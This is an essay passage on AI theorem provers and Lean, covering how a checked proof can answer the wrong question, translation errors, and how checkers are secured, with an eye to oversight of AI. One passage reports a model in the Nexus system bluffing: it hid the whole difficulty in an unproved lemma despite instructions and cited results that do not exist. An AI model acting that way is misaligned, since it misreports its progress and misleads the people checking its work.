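Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, uses a tree search similar to AlphaProof's. But its network began as a large pretrained language model, and the version Harmonic used for the 2025 Olympiad had over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion.

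*Aristotle* describes a proof search in which the network writes a hidden chain of thought in prose, as long or short as needed, before each step. The step consists of Lean tactics with English comments. The network cannot access its hidden reasoning later in the proof, so the comments serve as notes for the steps that follow.

The third use of prose is planning. A model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas that should each have a very short proof, and translates their statements into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas first and then the theorem. If the search fails, the model receives a list of the proved lemmas and replaces or adds to the others.

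*Lean-STaR* (2024) describes an earlier prover that also wrote a thought before each tactic. Its developers reasoned that finished Lean proofs omit the thinking behind each step, so a model trained only on them never sees that thinking. Harmonic's team had to force Aristotle to write comments early in training, but later the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them. The team takes this as confirmation that the comments help. It is some evidence that they do, but the habit could also have survived training because it was harmless.

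Aristotle solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, after people had translated the statements by hand. Problem 4 concerns infinite sequences in which each number depends on the divisors of the one before. Aristotle's informal argument confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that keeps decreasing. While turning the argument into Lean, it kept the main idea and fixed the mistake. The prose was useful to the prover despite the error, but a reader who had only the prose would have had to find the error.

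### Writing a whole proof at once

Other language models write the complete Lean proof before Lean checks any of it. Kripner and Straka point out that this is harder in one respect, because the model must work out itself which goals remain after each tactic. But developers can use an ordinary language model without building a tree search around it. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and then revises it until Lean accepts it. It also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, so neither design had a clear advantage there.

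Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe how they taught a model to plan such proofs in prose. Suppose the theorem is that if a + b = 2, then ab ≤ 1. A plan for it could look like this in Lean:

```
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a + b)^2 = 4 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim, and each `sorry` marks a gap. Lean allows gaps in a draft, but a finished proof can't have any. The plan works because (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab, so 4ab is at most 4.

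DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, analysed each training problem in prose and wrote a plan of this kind. A smaller prover then tried to fill the gaps. Ren and colleagues looked for problems that the smaller prover could not solve directly but could solve in pieces. They joined the completed Lean proofs to DeepSeek-V3's prose, which gave them several hundred examples of reasoning followed by a proof.

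After learning from these, the model was trained with reinforcement learning. In each round it wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and a proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The proofs often departed from the plans that preceded them, so Ren and colleagues penalised proofs that left out planned lemmas early in this training. This made the model more accurate, especially on complex theorems. Because the developers had to train the model to make its proofs match its plans, an overseer can't assume that a prover's prose describes the proof that follows it.

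Kimina-Prover, another system that writes whole proofs, learned from examples made in the opposite order. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers collected finished formal proofs, then had general-purpose models write reasoning that could have led to them.

### The same model with and without prose

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can also write Lean without writing prose first. Ren and colleagues tested both modes at two model sizes. Their comparison is the most direct measurement of what prose adds while a model is writing a proof. ProofNet is a set of undergraduate textbook problems, and PutnamBench contains 658 problems from the Putnam competition.

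| Test | Model size (parameters) | Attempts per problem | Lean only | Prose, then Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 7 billion | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| miniF2F | 7 billion | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| miniF2F | 671 billion | 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| miniF2F | 671 billion | 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| miniF2F | 671 billion | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet | 671 billion | 1,024 | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 7 billion | 1,024 | 23 solved | 11 solved |
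| PutnamBench | 671 billion | 1,024 | 16 solved | 49 solved |

On miniF2F, the larger model wrote an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt with prose and 762 without. The gain of 2.4 percentage points from prose on a single attempt is small for the added length, because the model could have made almost nine attempts without prose with the same total number of tokens.

The comparison changes with more attempts. At these averages, 32 attempts with prose use about 216,000 tokens and solved 82.4 percent of the problems, while 8,192 attempts without it use about 6.2 million tokens and solved 78.3 percent. Some problems seem to need a plan that the model rarely finds when it starts writing Lean immediately, however often it tries.

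The smaller model did better on PutnamBench without prose. It solved thirteen problems that the larger model had not, and Ren and colleagues noticed that it often used two facts about the sizes of sets that the larger model never used. Its better result without prose may therefore reflect one unusual technique more than any general disadvantage of prose.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of prose. The mode with prose had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and the larger model often included short English comments in its "Lean only" proofs. More importantly, both modes use a model trained on vast amounts of human text. Turning off the prose therefore shows what happens when a system fluent in language does not write out its reasoning, rather than when a system has no language.

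The gain might come from the extra tokens rather than from English, since thousands of them give the model more computation and somewhere to store intermediate results. If so, a system could get the same benefit from a scratchpad of vectors or private symbols, as Silver and Sutton expect. Testing this would require comparing prose with a non-linguistic scratchpad of similar capacity.

Prose also usually helps in smaller experiments, but it has to suit the prover. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports that an earlier model in the series did better with prose in most settings. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested the same model and found that its own reasoning helped more than a ready-made solution in ordinary language. In one failed proof, the supplied solution left out parameters and separate cases that Lean's tactics required.

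*ProofCompass* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) had more success giving that model outside help. A general language model wrote a summary of a proof and, if the prover's first attempts failed, picked useful lemmas out of them. With this guidance, the prover solved 55.3 percent of miniF2F in 128 attempts per problem, compared with 54.9 percent in 3,200 attempts on its own. The attempt count does not include the general model's work. *MechMath* (2026) tested a prover with and without an informal proof on only four Putnam problems. Removing the informal proof raised the cost, and the prover could no longer solve one of the four.

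Provers can also be improved without adding prose. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used more of the information that Lean already provides during training. When a proof fails, Lean can identify the first faulty tactic. Their method treats that tactic and everything after it as wrong but scores the earlier, valid steps separately. This raised one prover's miniF2F score from 56.7 to 59.2 percent with 64 attempts.

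Search can also make up for missing prose, at least in small models. Wang and colleagues' prover, which writes only tactics, scored 79.9 percent on miniF2F, while a version of Kimina-Prover of the same size scored 76.6 percent. But each of its attempts could include thousands of simulations, while each of Kimina-Prover's was a single written proof, so the scores don't show which method uses computing power more efficiently.

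### AlphaProof as a tool for a language model

In 2026, Google DeepMind tested a combination of the two approaches on open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts Lean proofs.

In the basic version, the model receives a formal statement with its proof missing, reasons in prose, and edits the file. Lean checks each draft and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model leaves a comment about what it has learned and starts a new session from that draft. Several copies of the model follow this process separately.

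The full version can also send any gap to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or neither. It also keeps a shared collection of drafts, which another language model ranks by comparing them with one another, and new attempts start from the more promising ones. The ranking is needed because Lean's check of an unfinished proof doesn't indicate how close the proof is to success.

One problem it solved, from 1996, shows how the parts work together. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for all large N, and the answer is no.

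In a session that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, AlphaProof, a specialised prover, filled in every missing step of a language model's draft except the central one. The language model wrote in prose that this goal was too large and split it into three. One was to find places where a power of 3 is very close to a power of 4, and another was to show that the sums leave large gaps there. AlphaProof then proved all three.

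Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from Paul Erdős and his collaborators that people had written in Lean. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. They also had Gemini translate 492 open conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. As a partial check on the translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that people confirmed were new and correctly translated.

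Lean also exposed a good deal of bluffing that might have looked convincing in prose, because unproved steps leave a visible gap in a Lean proof. In many failed drafts, the model moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that only slightly reworded the theorem, and it kept doing this even when instructed not to. In others, it relied on "established results" that did not exist.

### What happened to specialised search

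The researchers later ran simpler versions on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. The basic loop, without AlphaProof or the shared collection, solved all nine. Neither AlphaProof's tree search on its own nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any.

The additions still saved money on hard problems. On two of the six problems whose costs Tsoukalas and colleagues plot in their main comparison, the full version cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic loop. On the other four, it cost about twice as much. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a general shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around more capable language models, and expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink.

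The analysis covered only problems that the full version had solved, so it does not show how the basic loop would do on the other 344. It also tested AlphaProof without the training on variants that had produced its best Olympiad results. Still, AlphaProof's score of zero out of nine is hard to dismiss. These problems required a strong general model but not specialised search. This weakens the case for premise 3, since AlphaProof's search was the part of the system that came closest to working without language.

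### Proofs in prose, in Lean, or in both

Strong language models can do difficult mathematics without Lean. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, with solutions in prose that human judges marked. OpenAI used a general reasoning model, and Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini with extra training in mathematics. Like Aristotle and Seed-Prover, neither model solved the last problem.

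In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* contrasts this with Nexus, because OpenAI's model had to work through the whole argument in natural language, without Lean to catch mistakes along the way.

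Several later results were released in both prose and Lean. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for three-dimensional fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company said it had begun the work only a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean alone, Understanding AI reported.

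A language model can also translate a known proof into Lean on a large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, for which Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's technical account, Claude's proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, and two independent external checkers tested it. The account also includes passages of Claude's written reasoning.

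*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle produced a Lean proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model from OpenAI. A mathematician ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the simplified version became the basis for an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. Because the proof was in Lean, people could rely on the result before anyone had written that explanation.

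### Does the channel depend on language models?

Provers have continued to produce formal proofs as their methods have changed. AlphaProof searches without prose, Aristotle searches with it, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes whole proofs, and Nexus revises drafts in response to error messages. Lean's kernel can check all their proofs in the same way, and it could do the same for proofs from a system without language. This further supports premise 1, that a checker needs neither prose nor trust in the prover.

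But every one of these systems started from a network trained on human text, so they are less varied than they look. Their success shows that systems fluent in language can report their results in Lean, but not much about whether a system without language would have equally difficult results to report. Even if Lean worked perfectly for such a system, the system might have only easy theorems to report.

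The basic Nexus loop succeeded using only Gemini's strong general reasoning and Lean's error messages, without a dedicated search method. A general AI of another kind might therefore learn to write Lean without a specialised prover. But Gemini could draw on human mathematical writing when it planned a proof, and an AI without language would have to acquire that knowledge in some other form.

Kripner and Straka argue that the success of large models does not make search with small ones obsolete. A laboratory can apply a large language model to Lean almost as it is, whereas a search-based prover first needs specially structured proofs to learn from, a close connection to Lean and software to run the search. For provers that divide a proof into separate branches, as AlphaProof does, these existed only inside closed systems. Kripner and Straka say it is still an open question whether small search-based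 provers can compete at equal computing power. They add that the published figures for the computation used to train some open provers leave out the pretraining of the underlying language model, which takes on the order of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They also suggest that the best approach may combine search with language-model reasoning.

A fair comparison of this kind would help explain why specialised search has fallen behind. It would not show whether language is necessary, because NanoProof's network was also first trained on human text.

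## Who writes the statement, and whether the checker can be trusted

Lean's kernel can't confirm premise 4 of the argument, that the formal statement means what people intended, whether the proof comes from Nexus, AlphaProof or any other prover. A mistake in the formal statement is easy to miss, because the result is a correct proof of something else.

### How a correct proof can answer the wrong question

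Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an aircraft can run out of fuel. The tank holds a whole number of litres and the flight uses a whole number of litres, so the engineer asks for a proof that the difference is never negative:

```
example (tank used : ℕ) : tank - used ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

`ℕ` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean accepts this proof, which uses only the fact that no natural number is below 0. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 10 − 15 is 0, not −5. The statement is therefore true even of a flight that needs 15 litres from a 10-litre tank. The engineer should have written `used ≤ tank`, which nobody can prove without more information about the tank and the flight.

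Division can cause similar trouble, because Mathlib defines any real number divided by 0 as 0. Most people who were asked which real numbers equal their own reciprocals would answer 1 and −1. In Lean, the provable answer has three numbers:

```
1 / x = x ↔ x = -1 ∨ x = 0 ∨ x = 1
```

Here `↔` means "if and only if" and `∨` means "or". Zero is on the list because 1/0 is 0. A prover that tried to show that −1 and 1 were the only solutions would fail.

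Lean's designers and Mathlib's contributors chose these conventions deliberately. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, and returning an arbitrary value in the meaningless cases is often more convenient than proving at every use that those cases can't arise. Theorems that need to rule out those cases include a condition that does so. For example, the theorem that b · (a/b) = a assumes that b is not 0. The conventions create no contradictions, but they can mislead a reader who assumes that `-` and `/` mean exactly what they mean at school.

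Derivatives need the same care, because Mathlib sets a derivative to 0 wherever a function doesn't have one. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a public Lean version of a famous problem about fluids. Time starts at 0 in the problem, but an ordinary derivative at time 0 would also depend on negative times. The Lean version therefore uses a derivative that depends only on times from 0 onwards.

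### How often translations go wrong

Hubert and colleagues measured the accuracy of the Gemini-based translator that supplied AlphaProof's practice problems. Before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation each of 50 Olympiad and 50 Putnam problems. The table gives the share they considered correct.

| | All 50 | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Geometry |
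|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 60% | 81.3% | 76.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Putnam | 64% | 61.9% | 72.7% | – | 54.6% |

These translations had passed several automatic checks: a majority vote among drafts, a syntax check, a translation back into ordinary language for comparison, and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the result. Two fifths of the Olympiad translations were still wrong. The combinatorics figure is rough, since it seems to rest on only about 20 problems. But combinatorics problems often describe a game or a process in everyday words, whereas much of an algebra problem is already in symbols.

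Translators have probably improved a lot since then, because the language models they use have. But in 2026, people still checked the translations of the 44 integer-sequence conjectures that Nexus proved.

One automatic way to find a bad translation is to disprove it. If the original is a known theorem and the translation is false, the translator must have made a mistake. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained two language models for this, one to suggest counterexamples and one to prove in Lean that they work. They made practice problems by removing assumptions from about 322,000 proved theorems, which gave about 575,000 statements, many of them false.

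Any counterexample must break the missing assumption, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. For instance, if the word "positive" is dropped from the earlier theorem that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive number x, the statement fails only for numbers that aren't positive. Li and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for proving that a suggested number broke the assumption. This raised the success rate on held-back statements from about 43 to 49 percent, with one attempt per statement.

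They also tested the models on about 3,000 faulty translations of known theorems. The models disproved 174 with one attempt each and 313 with nine, while the best existing provers disproved 111 and 249. Even after nine attempts, the models failed to disprove about nine tenths of the translations. These figures don't show how often translators make mistakes, because the researchers had selected translations that seemed unprovable. Like the numerical test for geometry problems, the method also misses any mistranslation that happens to be true, such as `tank - used ≥ 0`.

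### Comparing a translation with a trusted one

If an expert has already translated a problem, a prover can compare a new translation with the expert's. Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that the two statements were equal. This is possible because one of Lean's standard axioms treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The statements `used ≤ tank` and `used < tank + 1` pass this test. Comparing `used ≤ tank` with `tank - used ≥ 0` fails, because only `tank - used ≥ 0` is true for every tank and every flight.

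Any two true statements imply each other, so 2 + 2 = 4 is logically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A sufficiently strong prover could therefore "confirm" that a translation was equivalent to the expert's version just by proving both, even if they meant different things. Hubert and colleagues used a version of AlphaProof with little computing power, which makes this less likely on hard problems. The risk remains on easy problems and grows as provers improve.

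The larger limitation is that the comparison needs a trusted translation. It works well for training a translator or measuring its accuracy, because experts can prepare the correct translations in advance. A new question usually has no expert translation to compare with. Even if several machine translations agree, they can all contain the same misreading.

### What mathematicians disputed about Navier–Stokes

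OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows that a statement can miss the intended question before anyone translates it into Lean. The equations describe the motion of a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f  
∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, and f is an outside force such as stirring. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who determines whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

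The official statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, offers four ways to solve the problem. Options A and B require a proof that smooth flows last forever when there is no outside force. Options C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down, and the solver may choose a force. A and C concern a fluid in unlimited space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats in every direction.

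OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The agents proved C, and D followed from it. The main theorem in OpenAI's paper is that, for every viscosity, some smooth force can take a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while its total energy stays finite. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

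The dispute about the statement was whether option C was the right question. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem without an outside force and want to know whether a fluid's own motion can make the equations break down. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who had helped to develop the method of using a force, defended it, arguing that all known fluids are subject to some outside force.

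On September 17, three other mathematicians published a proof that OpenAI's method needs a very contrived force and that the breakdown disappears without it, so nobody can answer the experts' question by making small changes to OpenAI's proof.

The Lean statement can therefore match option C exactly and still leave out the question many mathematicians wanted answered. Fefferman's text has allowed the force since 2000, so comparing the Lean statement with that text would have revealed no error.

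Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a 79-page paper on a breakdown with no outside force, which is the case most experts had in mind. In late November, Hindustan Times reported that outsiders could not yet check the paper fully because a data file needed for a key step was missing.

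### When the prose and the Lean differ

Another criticism concerned the paper that OpenAI published alongside its Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper with the proof and found that the two used different arguments. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch.

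The paper and the Lean proof differ in a lemma that limits how quickly the solution to an auxiliary equation can vary, given limits on how quickly the equation's input varies. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses m + 5, because the two proofs bound the solution with different infinite sums. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more, but it was strong enough for the Lean proof. The two proofs also bound the effect of pressure by different methods and reach different bounds.

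Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. They argue that it doesn't guarantee the argument in the paper, though they don't say the paper is wrong. They illustrate this with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound.

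This is likely because a model usually produces such translations by revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The model uses the prose as a guide, but nothing in the process rewards it for keeping the same argument. Translating the Lean back into prose wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

Language models can help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the lemma on derivatives, it found the mismatch in less than four minutes. But they had already told it which lemma to examine and that they suspected a problem.

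### Putting questions to a system without language

A prover without language would publish no prose paper, so this kind of mismatch could arise only if someone else wrote one. But the prover also couldn't help people clarify a question. A language model given option C could point out that the outside force might make the problem easier and ask whether that was acceptable. Because the prover accepts only formal statements, whoever poses the question must write it formally and understand what every definition includes.

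People could still test a statement by asking further formal questions. An engineer who doubted `tank - used ≥ 0` could set the tank to 10 and the fuel used to 15, then ask the prover to disprove the statement. The prover would instead prove it true, which would reveal the mistake. Nexus passed a similar test when it proved that formal definitions gave the right opening terms of integer sequences. For Navier–Stokes, someone could ask for the same result with f = 0.

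A prover can also identify assumptions that a proof does not use, as AlphaGeometry did with a problem from 2004. An unused assumption may mean that the theorem is more general than people expected, or that the statement is wrong. A person still has to decide which, and to think of the right test questions.

### Are statements short enough to inspect?

A natural reply is that people can read the statement even when they can't read the proof, because statements are usually far shorter. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on two lines:

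```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
  (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Claude's proof of it takes about 13 million lines, but anyone who knows what powers and natural numbers are can learn to read the statement in a few minutes. The statement also has no subtraction or division to cause trouble, so the reply is convincing for a theorem like this.

It is less convincing when the statement depends on many new definitions. To understand such a statement, a reader must understand its definitions, the definitions those use, and so on back to something familiar. If a statement uses three new definitions, each of which uses three more, and this continues for four levels, the reader may have to inspect 120 definitions. Any of them could contain a mistake like the one in the fuel example.

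The Navier–Stokes problem has already caused this kind of difficulty. In January 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed an earlier announcement of a proof that relied on a public Lean version of the problem. Tomas Skrivan thought this version was wrong and asked whether experts had checked it. Skrivan remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and pointed out that each solution had a real number T as its end time. The Clay problem asks whether solutions last forever, so a statement that required them to last only until some finite time would be much weaker.

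Definitions in Mathlib are generally safer than ones a prover invents, because many people have used them and a mistake is likely to cause problems in later proofs. People need to inspect any invented definition that appears in the statement, but not those that appear only inside the proof, because the kernel checks that the proof still reaches the stated conclusion.

This would matter more in research than in competitions. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof worked within a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones. If people wrote a question using familiar definitions and an AI without language answered it, they could understand the result. But if the AI's main discovery was a new concept, they would have to work out from the formal definition what it was and why it mattered.

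Bastounis and colleagues also argue that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Suppose a text says "let t be the time at which this program stops". If the program never stops, there is no such time, so a translator may not be able to determine whether the phrase refers to anything. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but experts may still be able to reliably translate the much simpler statements that people usually want to prove.

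### Checking the checker

Even a well-chosen statement is of little use if the checker accepts a bad proof. People can guard against this by controlling the axioms, checking the proof with several kernels, and comparing the proved statement with a reference copy.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could make any theorem easy to prove by adding it as an axiom, so people need to know which axioms a proof relies on, and Lean can list them. Hubert and colleagues allowed AlphaProof only the three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an object from any collection that is not empty. The third lets a proof treat objects as equal when a definition groups them together, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

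noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this kind of check on ten proofs from OpenAI. The main files had no gaps and no added axioms. They also avoided a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler for part of the checking, which would have increased the amount of code that people had to trust. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that non-standard assumptions or mismatched statements had recently come to light in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, so these checks are more than a formality.

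Kernels can have faults too, and developers have found and fixed some in several proof assistants. Checking the same proof with kernels written by different people helps guard against this, because a programming mistake in one kernel is unlikely to appear in the same form in another. Lean's main kernel is written in C++, and there are others in Rust and in Lean itself. Lean can export a finished proof as a list of basic expressions, which another kernel can check without running the original tactics.

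Mathematicians used several checkers on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. This is strong evidence, but the checkers are not completely independent. They implement the same logical rules, so their developers could misunderstand a rule in the same way. More checkers also don't help if the statement is wrong, which is why Hindustan Times emphasises that experts certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as well as the proof.

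A tool called Comparator helps people confirm which statement a proof establishes. They give it a trusted file with the statement but not its proof, and the prover's file with the finished proof. Comparator checks that the statement and the definitions it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts it. People then don't have to search the prover's file, which may contain millions of lines, to find out what Lean checked. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes repository includes instructions for using Comparator, according to codekk's copy of its documentation.

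Comparator is most useful when the trusted file comes from someone other than the prover's developers. Google DeepMind's Lean versions of Clay's four options could serve as the trusted file for Navier–Stokes. If a prover has used different definitions, it can add a proof that its own theorem implies the reference statement. The kernel checks this proof too, so people need to inspect only the reference statement and the definitions it uses.

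## What a checked proof tells an overseer, and what it leaves out

When the statement is right and the checkers work, people can rely on the result, but an overseer may want more than that. Suppose an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A checked proof gives everything needed to a mathematician whose own theorem assumes the hypothesis, because she only needs to know that it is true. It gives less to a number theorist who wants to know why it is true, and very little to someone supervising the AI, who may care more about what the system did along the way and what it was aiming at. Premise 5, that a checked proof tells an overseer enough, therefore depends on what the overseer wants to know.

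### A famous result in Lean alone

The Riemann hypothesis became a full-scale trial of formal-only reporting in November 2026. Levent Alpöge had worked on it with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On November 20, he published a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, totaling about 17 million lines. The files prove the hypothesis and also its generalized form for Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions with the same link to primes. The proof was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

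The case shows what it is like to receive a major result with almost no explanation, but because Claude is a language model, it can't tell us what a system without language could discover.

Alpöge explained why in the note. Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. Claude could turn the proof into prose, but the result was unreadable. Its Theorem 1 began by observing that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. The note put the length at over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was 60,000.

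### Confirmed in a day

According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the code, two files contain the whole claim, so people had to read very little to know what the proof established. One file defines four propositions. The other proves those four and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. Mathlib already included a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Claude's wording of it.

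Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran the whole archive through Lean's kernel on the university's servers. A second kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. Neither kernel found an error, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, as Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

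Lean source files can run code while Lean processes them, so a hostile author might try to interfere with the check. Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also checked an export of the proof that can't run code. Two of their checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. On November 21, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

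Confirming a proof by reading it takes much longer. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof without AI and shared the draft, about 900 pages long, with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reported that they were still working through it after the Lean proof had passed.

The speed depends on having no extra assumptions to examine. On November 29, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further functions. Its Lean proof compiles but assumes three outside results as axioms. Somebody still has to compare these axioms with the published theorems they are meant to express, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Until then, the kernel's approval shows only that the new theorem follows from the three axioms.

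### What mathematicians have understood since

Mathematicians understand the last stage of the argument best. It turns a limit on certain sums over primes into the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, plots one such sum:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, with the sum over all n up to y.

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. G measures how far the primes up to y deviate from their expected density. Each zero of Riemann's function (an input where its value is 0) with real part β adds a wave to G that grows roughly like y to the power β. The hypothesis is that β is 1/2 for every zero except some known ones that cause no trouble. These other zeros are symmetric, so one with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part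 0.6. Ruling out any β above 1/2 would therefore prove the hypothesis.

Suppose there were a zero at 0.6. Claude's proof constructs combinations of such sums, weighted so that the zero's wave can't cancel out. It shows that, for any small ε, these combinations stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout some stretches of numbers, and that such stretches occur as far out as one likes. With ε = 0.01, the ceiling is x^0.59. When x is 10¹⁰⁰, the wave would reach a height of about 10⁶⁰, ignoring constant factors, and the ceiling is 10⁵⁹. The wave would break through it, so the zero can't exist. A smaller ε deals with a zero closer to 1/2. The proof needs no matching floor, because a wave that swings both ways must hit the ceiling sooner or later.

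It is much harder to understand why the ceiling holds. The proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. Alpöge's note credits Claude with the startling length of the chains. The proof also draws on several other branches of number theory, and Alpöge admits little mastery of one of them.

Most accounts so far explain the last stage of the proof but only outline the hard one. On December 2, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note proving that the Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper limit on one weighted sum, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. MeteoWeb reports that Holtz refers readers to the Lean proof for the limit itself. The second version of Rubinstein's guide, which is 265 pages long, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical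 language but proves none of them outright.

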